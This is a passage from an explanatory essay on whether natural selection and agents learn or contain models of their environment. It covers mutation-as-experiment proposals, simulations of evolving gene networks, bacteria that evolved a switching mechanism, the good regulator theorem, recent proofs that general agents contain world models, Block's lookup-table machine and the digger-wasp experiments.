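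That would require mutation to fit the environment. A coastguard considers how fast boats travel when deciding how widely to spread the probability of a boat's location. But mutations come from copying errors and damage to DNA, and their rate may be unrelated to how often the environment changes. Akyıldız accepts that the mutation process could evolve to suit the environment, but would still call the result tracking.

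### Mutations as experiments

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, treats the trouble with mutation as a reason to replace the comparison to Bayesian learning. In Iacovacci's proposal, every mutation is a small natural experiment in which the parent is the untreated control and the mutant offspring is the treated subject. They share an environment and all their genes except the changed one, so the difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. Selection then keeps the mutations that do no harm.

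The blindness of mutation makes natural selection look unintelligent, but it also makes selection's experiments fair, as random assignment does in a drug trial. Researchers assign patients to the drug at random so that the groups don't differ in other ways. If useful mutations arose mainly in cells that were already healthy, a comparison between mutants and non-mutants would exaggerate how much the mutations helped.

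Iacovacci also divides the change in a population's average fitness, w̄, into two parts:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄ + E[wτ] / w̄

Var(w) is the variance in fitness among the parents. For each type of parent, τ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes in the offspring, and E[wτ] is the population average of w times τ. In the example with one mutant in ten, average fitness rises from 1.2 to 1.6 in the first generation. Selection contributes 0.3 of this and mutation 0.1. Mutation raises average fitness here only because most of the population belongs to the less fit type, whose offspring become fitter when they mutate. In a well-adapted population most mutations are harmful, so the second term is negative.

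The proof applies to asexual organisms with one copy of each gene, in a constant environment. It also assumes an infinite population, which excludes luck. In a real population, a helpful mutation may vanish because its only carrier happens to die. The simple version of the proof also doesn't hold where one individual's fitness depends on what others are like.

Iacovacci's comparison explains why selection can pick out real causes rather than coincidences. But "inference" seems too strong a word for what selection does. Researchers who finish a trial know which treatment they gave, and they can use the result to choose the next one. In a population, the only result is a number of descendants, and nothing in this scheme makes the next mutation better than the last.

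### Can evolution generalise?

Learning theory explains how small adjustments can build up knowledge from past experience that then guides future behaviour. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) make the stronger claim that evolution can do this too. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already treated evolution as a restricted form of learning to work out what it can achieve. Watson and Szathmáry's argument depends on selection changing more than the mix of types in a population. It can also change how organisms develop, and so which new variants are likely to appear, as Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) emphasise in *Evolutionary Connectionism*.

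As a body develops, its genes switch one another on and off. If an environment favours animals in which genes A and B are both active, a mutation that makes A help to switch on B will tend to spread. Later, any mutation that activates A is likely to activate B as well. This resembles the way a connection between nerve cells strengthens when they fire together, although here mutation and selection do the strengthening. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier work had shown the two processes to be mathematically equivalent. Just as a neural network stores patterns, a gene network can store several body plans that did well in the past and produce them again later.

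Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested both whether populations in simulated evolution retained old solutions and whether they could cope with new problems. The organisms were circuits made of simple logic gates, and a string of bits encoded each circuit's wiring. A circuit's fitness was how often it gave the right output. One goal was to output "yes" if the first two inputs differed or the last two did. The goal stayed the same for some populations and changed every 20 generations for others. Each new goal used the same kinds of parts as the old one, such as checking whether two inputs were equal instead of whether they differed.

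After a few thousand generations, the circuits with changing goals could often adapt to a change within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved for a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations when their goal changed. Parter and colleagues found a few positions in the evolved genome where a single change altered a whole section of the circuit without affecting the others.

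The researchers then set goals that neither kind of population had met. If the new goal had the familiar structure but one unfamiliar part, descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 70% of competitions between the two. On randomly chosen goals, neither side had an advantage. The researchers also evolved RNA molecules to fold into particular shapes. Past changes in the target shape helped these molecules form new combinations of familiar parts, but made no significant difference when a part was new.

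The ability to adapt quickly was also easy to lose. It declined within a few tens of generations when the researchers fixed the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits. Adaptable circuits tended to use more gates than the current goal required, so selection removed what had made them adaptable.

Kouvaris and colleagues studied when evolution generalises and when it only memorises. They simulated a gene network that produced insect-like bodies from four features, such as wings and antennae. Eight combinations of features formed a family of possible targets, but selection favoured only three of them, in turn. The researchers then gave the evolved network random starting conditions to see which bodies it tended to produce.

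When the target changed every two generations, the network produced a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed only every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At intermediate rates the network learned all three, and occasionally produced three other members of the family that selection had never favoured.

With more time, the networks got better at making the three familiar bodies and worse at making the rest of the family. Machine learning researchers call this over-fitting, which happens when a program learns the accidents of its examples along with the general pattern. Shalizi describes an extreme Bayesian case, in which a hypothesis is just the first 13,127 observations repeated forever, so it fits perfectly until the next observations arrive.

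Kouvaris and colleagues tried remedies from machine learning. Adding random variation to the targets helped a little, as did penalising strong connections between genes. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked best. The network then lost the links between features that had merely happened to occur together, kept the links within each feature, and produced all eight bodies. If the penalty was too high, however, the network learned nothing.

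These simulations answer an old objection, that selection cannot favour an ability that will be useful only later. A mutation spread only if it raised fitness immediately, and the simpler networks spread because maintaining connections reduced fitness. Their ability to produce new bodies was a side effect. But the researchers had made later environments resemble earlier ones, and had chosen a family of bodies that suits sparse networks because its features can vary independently. In nature, the next environment may not be a new combination of old parts.

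*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that some biological networks can adapt and generalise without selection. If so, selection might sometimes preserve adaptations that it did not produce, and in those cases it would act more like a memory than a learner.

### Bacteria that evolved a useful way to mutate

In 2025 Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, reported that living bacteria had evolved to produce useful mutations more often. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which takes two forms in a still tube of broth. One form produces a lot of cellulose and builds a mat at the surface. The other doesn't, but can live on a mat built by its neighbours. Once there is a mat, mutants that don't build have the advantage. When they have used up the oxygen, mat builders have the advantage again.

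The experimenters set up four groups of eight lineages. They grew mat builders for six days and then looked for colonies of the other form. If they found any, they used a single colony to start a new tube, which had three days to produce mat builders. Each switch therefore needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required form, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same group.

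All the lineages in one group died out at the 48th switch. In two other groups, the winning lineages had lost the use of a DNA repair gene, and their mutation rates rose at least 300-fold across the genome. The higher rates helped them to switch, but would also have produced many mutations unrelated to switching.

The fourth group survived 80 switches without a rise in its general mutation rate. The experimenters identified 548 mutations affecting 84 of its genes. Over time, one regulatory gene came to account for most of the switches. More than half of the switch-causing mutations in this gene added or removed copies of the same seven-letter stretch of DNA.

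Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of a seven-letter stretch causes everything after it to be misread. This disables the gene and turns the cell into a mat builder. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, since 21 extra letters can be read in threes. Repeated stretches also make the two strands of DNA more likely to slip out of line when the cell copies its DNA, which adds or removes repeats. A lineage with the first extra copy was about five times as likely to survive the next switch as one that had changed form through any other mutation. With five extra copies, this kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as common in the gene as in the ancestor's. Extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

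The gene had mutated 24 times before the lineages that relied on this mechanism took over. Some of these mutations damaged the protein, and others compensated by increasing the gene's activity, eventually to 30 times the original level. Higher activity also makes a gene more likely to mutate. Each step had spread because it produced the form needed at the time.

In a further experiment, 32 lineages started with one extra copy and had to switch every 24 hours, in populations a thirtieth of the size. Most made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the next switch. The lineages that had gained copies instead eventually made up the whole experiment. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

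### Is this foresight?

In that last experiment, losing a copy and gaining copies gave the same result on the first day and different results only on the second, so the survivors look as if they had planned ahead. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) quotes Rainey, the study's senior author, as saying that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The foresight is only apparent, because most of the lineages changed in the way that led to extinction, and the experimenters then replaced them with copies of lineages that had not.

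The repeated DNA carries information, since a biologist could reasonably guess from the number of copies how often the bacteria's ancestors had to switch. It also gives the cells something like the well-matched tracker that Akyıldız describes, because the mutation rate has come to suit the pace of change. But the cell does not use this information to predict when the next change will come, whereas a bird that moves uphill when it sees snow is at least responding to a sign of what is coming. If the experimenters stopped alternating the conditions, the gene would go on producing the unwanted form.

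The mutations are still blind in the biologists' sense, because the bias comes entirely from earlier selection. But a blind mutation is now much more likely to be useful, as long as the same two challenges keep returning.

The experiment also relied on strict rules, including the replacement of failed lineages, without which all four groups would soon have died out. Even so, only one group evolved the repeating sequence. Barnett and colleagues accept that such strong selection between lineages is probably rare in nature. They expect it in disease-causing bacteria, which must change repeatedly to escape the immune system. These bacteria have many genes with similar repeats.

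A lineage can accumulate information about its past, and in simulations it can generalise to related problems, so evolution can be called a learner in a broad sense. But it does not act on understanding, because nothing in the process compares the predicted results of different actions and chooses one.

### Mother Nature

Dennett described natural selection as a reasoner. He often called it "Mother Nature" and wrote of what she had discovered or preferred. This extended his intentional stance, the strategy of explaining something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought that treating selection as a designer helps biologists discover the free-floating reasons behind an organ or a behaviour, but he did not think that selection had a mind or could see ahead.

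The philosopher von Bülow objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs explain nothing. The birds with the inborn snow rule show why this objection is serious. Their rule, to nest on the hillside in snowy springs, spread because birds that had it left more offspring. We explain nothing more by saying that Mother Nature gave them the rule because she wanted them to raise young and believed that snow meant floods.

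A person's beliefs are different because they may not match the facts. Two campers may see the same snow on the same mountains, but only the one who expects a flood will move uphill. If the other is wrong about the river, that mistake explains why the tent stays where it is. When people build the dam and the birds keep climbing the hill, their behaviour follows from which of their ancestors bred. We could say that Mother Nature now has a false belief, but we don't need one to explain what the birds do.

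Dennett could reply that this leaves the most useful part of his approach intact. Asking why a termite mound has its shape, as if someone had designed it, may lead a biologist to the answer. That is a good defence of looking for reasons in nature. But the biologist can find the reason for the mound's shape without supposing that anything believed it before termites built the first mound.

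## Must an agent that does well contain a model of its environment?

Birds that inherit the snow rule choose good nesting sites although nothing in them predicts a flood. But they make only one choice a year, and it always serves the same goal. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that an agent with wider abilities must contain a model of its environment, whether it got those abilities from selection, learning or a designer.

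### The good regulator theorem

The best-known proof of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered regulators, which respond to disturbances to keep an outcome steady. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, the regulator is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

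Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the same thing happens every time, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. Two outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 70% and 30% give 0.88. The best regulator makes the entropy as low as the situation allows.

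Suppose that when the system is in a certain state, the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If A is more common overall, always producing A in that state would make the outcomes less varied. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome from a given state. It may still alternate between actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes exactly one action in each state of the system.

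They called this correspondence between states and actions a model of the system. They concluded that a brain can regulate successfully only by forming models of its environment. These models need not be built deliberately and may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved".

More than 1,700 works have cited Conant and Ashby's paper, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but it proves less than its title states. Conant and Ashby concede that some of the best regulators are needlessly complicated and so are not models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of the paper in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, and note that the mathematician John Baez and the researcher John Wentworth had already criticised the theorem in blog posts.

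Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He objects that almost anything can count as a model under its definition. A regulator that copied the system's state into its output would qualify, however complicated the system was, and so would one that did the same thing in every state, if that happened to work best. He also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything from limited evidence. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a broken thermostat that kept a room at exactly 40 degrees would get a perfect score.

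Wentworth's version adds conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and learns only later which task it has to perform. It is like a visitor who studies a city map in a hotel lobby and can take away only a few notes. "Left, then second right" is enough if the visitor will certainly go to the station, but if somebody may later name any address in the city, the notes have to include everything about the streets that could affect a route.

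Wentworth's proof assumes that the regulator makes the best possible choice in every task and stores no more than it needs to do so. It also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the evidence suggests about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Under these assumptions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the evidence, which is a model in a much more ordinary sense. But no animal makes perfect choices or has a perfectly economical memory, so the proof doesn't apply directly to animals.

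### The world as its own best model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep sensing and acting without building representations of their surroundings.

A robot may be able to cross a cluttered room without a model of it. It could store the position of every chair and plan a route between them, or it could just turn away from whatever is close in front of it. If someone moves a chair, the stored positions will be wrong, but a robot that reacts to what it senses can still avoid the chair. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simple artificial systems, have built many agents that work this way. In a classic thought experiment, a small vehicle has two light sensors and two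 motors, with each sensor driving the motor on the opposite side. Light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers towards a lamp, although it is hard to identify anything in its wiring as a model of lamps.

Looking works only if the agent can see what it needs to know before it has to act. A robot can see a chair before reaching it, but the birds in the valley have to choose a nesting site before a flood comes, so they need either a rule that has worked in the past or some way of predicting floods.

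### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers all good regulators, including those that seem to have no model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that it never leaves once inside. A situation is a state of the agent together with a state of the environment. Their theorem is that an observer can interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives information.

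A simplified thermostat shows how this works. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Once it is running normally, the heater is either on at 19 or 20 degrees or off at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off.

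These beliefs change as they should. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, a minute later it must be at 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20. The thermostat then switches off, and the observer says it believes the room is at 20 or 21. That belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but it is still true, and Virgo and colleagues let agents forget information. All the temperatures the thermostat believes possible are comfortable, so the observer can describe it as acting to achieve a goal that it believes it is achieving.

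The same reasoning applies to a doorstop. If its job is to keep a door open, and the door stays open, an observer can say that the doorstop believes the door is open. But a doorstop has only one state, so this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with every clue. They expect most systems of interest to fall between the two, but their proof gives no way to measure where a given system falls.

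The observer also chooses what to count as the agent, what goal to give it, and which set of situations to use. By choosing differently, the observer can attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues see this as a mathematical approach related to Dennett's intentional stance. They add that the interpretation isn't arbitrary, because only some patterns of behaviour support it.

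The theorem does not show that the thermostat contains a model of heating. The thermostat's one switch carries some information about the temperature, but the observer supplied the fact that a heater warms the room by a degree a minute. Someone who took the thermostat apart could learn the temperatures at which it switches, but not how fast the room cools. A stronger theorem would show that someone who did not know how the environment worked could learn this from the agent.

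### Questioning an agent

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem of this kind in 2025. The term "world model" is still loosely defined, according to Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability is how likely a certain action in a certain state is to lead to a certain next state. Someone who knew all of them could simulate the environment.

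The agents are goal-conditioned, which means that the policy selects an action based on a goal as well as the agent's history. A simple goal is to reach some state, either immediately or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth, n, is the number of goals in the sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the alternative more likely to succeed.

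The agent can fall short of the best possible agent, but only up to a limit set by its failure rate, δ. If δ is 0.1, then for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable chance. The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and probabilities that don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, can see which state it is in, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

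To see how the proof works, suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure and can't watch the door gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot must press a green or a blue button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. Pressing a button commits the robot to one alternative, and the experimenter needs to see only which button it presses.

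When k is 0, green will almost certainly fail, because it requires the door to stay shut all ten times. Raising k makes green easier and blue harder. With k at 6, green has a 35% chance of success and blue 65%. With k at 7, green has a 62% chance and blue 38%. A perfect agent therefore switches from blue to green at 7, and from this the experimenter estimates that the door opens seven times out of ten.

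An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because the wrong button would reduce its chances by much more than a tenth. If the failure rate could be as high as 0.5, the switch might come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8. The experimenter can recover all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

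Each attempt at the door involves two steps, getting there to push it and seeing the result, and pressing the button is one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that for an agent that can handle goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, goals of depth 11 limit the error in the estimate to √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At depth 101, the limit is √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07.

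| Probability of the event, P | Failure rate, δ | Largest error at depth 11 | At depth 101 | At depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. But an agent limited to goals of depth 11 could treat an event that happens one time in a hundred as impossible, because an error of 0.05 is five times the event's probability. A bird might do well at a wide range of everyday goals and still have no information about a flood that comes once in a century.

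### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Such an agent can be perfect without containing enough information to narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

This is because the agent only needs to know which action is best. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, the agent should push, whether pushing works 90% of the time or 2%. Its choices are also consistent with an environment where all actions have the same effects, since any choice would be perfect there.

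This still allows for a lot of model-free learning, like that of Thorndike's cats, and for Brooks's robots as long as each step they take depends only on what is in front of them. But Brooks's wider claim, that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents without representations, is harder to defend for agents with long-term goals. The robot at the door must press a button before it has made any of its ten attempts, so it can't use the world as its model.

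Brooks could still reply that the theorem doesn't require a separate component that represents the world. An engineer could build an agent only from connections between sensing and acting, and if it became general enough, the information about its environment would be spread through those connections. Richens and colleagues would agree, since they argue that any sufficiently general agent trained without an explicit model learns an implicit one.

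### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. The researchers trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then asked each agent to choose, for example, between getting a certain result many times in a row and avoiding it a certain number of times in a row.

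For agents with 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average with goals of depth 10 and by 0.155 with the deepest goals. For agents with 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the goals became deeper. Making the goals deeper than about 200 no longer helped. The remaining error is roughly what one would expect from 10,000 random steps, in which an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts is off by about 0.03 on average. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

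Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure worked anyway because their average performance was good. However, the agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from experience. The procedure used only their choices, not that model. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether agents that learn by model-free methods acquire one.

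### Chance and hidden states

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that agents act predictably and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose partly at random. For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 attempts, the largest possible error rises from about 0.07 to about 0.12.

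Cifuentes also proves that the result holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, but it is true because the goals still refer to what really happens. A blind robot with no time limit can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, without ever finding out whether it succeeded. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens. If the goals referred instead to what the robot observes, it could do well without this knowledge.

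The blind robot could not have learned from its own experience how often the door opens, but selection could have given it the right policy. If robots that chose the wrong button left fewer copies, later generations would choose better, because the number of copies each robot left would depend on what the door did and not on what the robot noticed. So selection can use information that no individual has.

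*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average regret. The agent bets on whether something will happen if it carries out certain actions. If the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets against it a tenth of the time, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its bets, when it could have won 80%. Its regret, the shortfall as a share of the best possible result, is 7.5%. Conversely, low regret implies that the agent rarely makes the wrong bet, except when the odds are nearly even and a wrong bet adds little regret.

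Nayebi uses these bets to show when an agent needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, such as an empty clearing at dusk, but a predator is 80% likely to appear after one and 20% likely after the other. If both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, the agent will bet the same way after each, and its average regret over the two will be at least 37.5%. An agent with lower average regret must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

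The memory needs to distinguish between two histories only if they call for different bets and those bets are part of the test. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must represent a difference that none of its tasks depends on. Even a perfect record on simple bets may not reveal the exact probabilities, since an agent would bet the same way whether the predator's chance of appearing was 60% or 90%. To recover them, Nayebi has the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with a range of known odds.

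### When the environment itself changes

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. A 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt concerns agents whose environment changes. According to the 2025 paper, this proof showed that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

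An agent may need to know more to cope with changed environments than with changed goals. Suppose a river is always high when the fields beside it are under water. The river may be flooding the fields, or water from the fields may be draining into the river. An agent that can predict when the river will be high and the fields flooded can plan journeys across the valley without knowing which explanation is right. But if people build a bank between the river and the fields, the agent has to know which causes the other to predict where the water will be.

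Causal models differ in how much information they contain. An agent can use the transition probabilities to predict what is likely to happen if it takes each action, but Nayebi proves that these probabilities don't generally determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. For instance, a doctor who knows that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it can't tell from these rates whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway.

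In the 2024 and 2025 proofs, the agent receives a description of the change or the goal, and the model is contained in how it responds to that description. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must find out for themselves which environment they are in. If two environments call for different actions in the same situation, and the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must tend to be in a different state in each environment when it reaches that situation.

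The valley before and after the dam is a case of this kind. A bird that chooses well in both must base its decision on something besides the snow, perhaps a memory of having seen the dam. A single mark for "dam" or "no dam" would be enough, without any information about how dams hold back water. To show that a model can be recovered from memory, Yamin and colleagues must therefore also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the results of a range of additional test goals.

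### What this means for selection

None of these proofs depends on how the agent came to exist. Richens and colleagues assume only that it is competent, and they apply their conclusion to natural agents as well as artificial ones. So if natural selection produces an animal that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals in its environment, the animal contains a model of that environment, even though selection itself has no model. The animal might inherit the model or a way of learning one.

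Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help to explain the evolution of intelligence. In other theories, abilities such as imagination and causal reasoning evolved in response to particular pressures, like unpredictable food supplies or life in large groups. Richens and colleagues instead propose that an animal would need a model if it had to reach various goals in only a few attempts, perhaps because a mistake could kill it. The model could then support these abilities.

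The goals in the proof are much stranger than the ones animals pursue. No animal has to decide whether a branch will break at most three times in ten. These goals are close to being questions about probability, so it is less surprising that an agent that handles them well contains the answers. Cifuentes makes a similar observation about the versions for agents with limited sight, where the only reasoning needed is working out which alternative is more likely. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also require a model, but they leave finding them to future work. Until someone does that work, it is hard to know whether finding food, mates and shelter requires a model.

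The theorem doesn't apply to organisms with a single narrow task, such as the bacteria on the ampicillin plate or the birds with the snow rule, because it assumes an agent that can do a variety of things. Their success therefore doesn't contradict it.

Richens and colleagues show that the agent contains a model in the sense that its policy encodes the model's information. They do not show that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows.

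An agent could in principle have the information without using it. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Questions about 50 attempts at each would take about 100,000 answers, each a choice between two buttons. Selection could conceivably produce an agent with a list of all these answers and fixed directions for getting from any state to any other. An experimenter could then recover an accurate model from its choices. But the agent would not be acting on understanding, because it would never predict anything or compare the results of different actions.

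It is much less plausible that the agent relies on a list of stored answers if it can handle every goal, not just the ones in the proof. In the same small environment, there are about 2 to the power of 400 goals with just two steps and two alternatives. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no agent could store a separate answer for each. It would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and the obvious candidate is a model that it consults. But this is a practical argument, and the theorem doesn't prove its conclusion. To find out whether a real agent uses its model, researchers need other evidence, such as how an animal behaves when its usual route no longer works, or what a trained network does when they alter its internal states.

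## How can an observer tell whether an animal acts on understanding?

An animal that does well in its usual surroundings may be predicting the results of its actions, or it may have a suitable response ready for each situation it normally meets. The two birds that nested uphill in snowy springs behaved identically for twenty years, so an observer could not see how they differed until the dam. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this problem, an imaginary machine that replies intelligently to anything anyone could type but has no intelligence.

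### Block's machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Even simple programs can fool people for a while. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords such as "father" and printing a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore sets human judges aside and supposes that someone has found a good definition of a sensible reply. He asks whether a machine that could reply sensibly to anything for an hour would have to be intelligent.

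People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list all the ones in which one speaker always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each later remark, using only the conversations that match everything typed so far. It never gives a stupid reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, someone could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once just by copying each one's moves against the other.

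Block argues that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own even though programmers made it, just as people do even though their parents helped to produce them. He also accepts that Martians with mental processes quite different from ours could be as intelligent as we are. He claims only that producing good behaviour by looking it up in a list isn't intelligent. The argument also applies beyond conversation. If a robot's senses can distinguish only a finite number of signals, its programmers could in principle list every sequence of signals it might receive, with a suitable movement for each.

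*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that whether the machine is intelligent depends on the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its inner processes. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) replies that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorising answers. The list would certainly be too long to store, like a list of answers for every two-step goal. Even if the judge had just 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations.

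This doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is, not what anyone could build. But it helps people who study real animals, because a rat's brain and genes can hold ready-made responses to only a limited range of situations. If a rat does the right thing in a situation that neither it nor its ancestors have met, a stored response is a less likely explanation. Researchers therefore test for understanding by changing something and watching what the animal does.

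### The wasp that checks her nest

The most famous of these tests involves digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside. She comes back out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the version that cognitive scientists tell, she never pulls the cricket straight in, and once repeated the routine forty times. Dennett used the story for about thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter, who also made it famous, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

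In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the observations had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. But he also visited a second colony of the same species, where the first wasp he tested dragged her cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre, who rejected evolution and thought instincts never changed, treated these wasps as exceptions. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the experiment on one wasp on three days. Each time, she stopped making the extra visit after at most seven repetitions.

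The engineer Dean Wooldridge brought the story to cognitive scientists in a 1963 book. He probably took it from a popular work on biology that described Fabre's wasp and the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph, but he left out the Peckhams' wasp.

Jane Brockmann published a much larger test in 1985. She put the prey of 31 wasps in up to 15 different places around the nest. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. In a second test with 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five escaped.

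The visit may also have a use. Walter Teschner pointed out in 1959 that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they have to go in before they can pull the prey in. Brockmann thought the routine helped keep prey from getting stuck. Teschner also watched a wasp that nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar slid away six times before she could turn and grab it. The seventh time, she dragged it by the middle to a point above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

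A related wasp looks after several nests at once and visits each one before deciding how much food to bring. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his wife changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial plaster nest and found that what a wasp saw on her visit affected how much she brought that day and the next. But the same wasps repeated the routine up to twenty times when Baerends moved their prey.

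The test measures how rigid one piece of behaviour is, but it doesn't settle whether the wasps understand what they are doing. A wasp that finally skips the visit may have worked out that it is pointless, or her tendency to go inside may have faded with repetition. If she keeps going in, she may be running through a fixed sequence, but checking every time takes little effort and could save her young if parasites sometimes get into the burrow. To find out whether an animal predicts results, an experimenter needs to make a change that would draw different responses from an animal that predicts and one that only repeats what has worked.

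### Belief and desire

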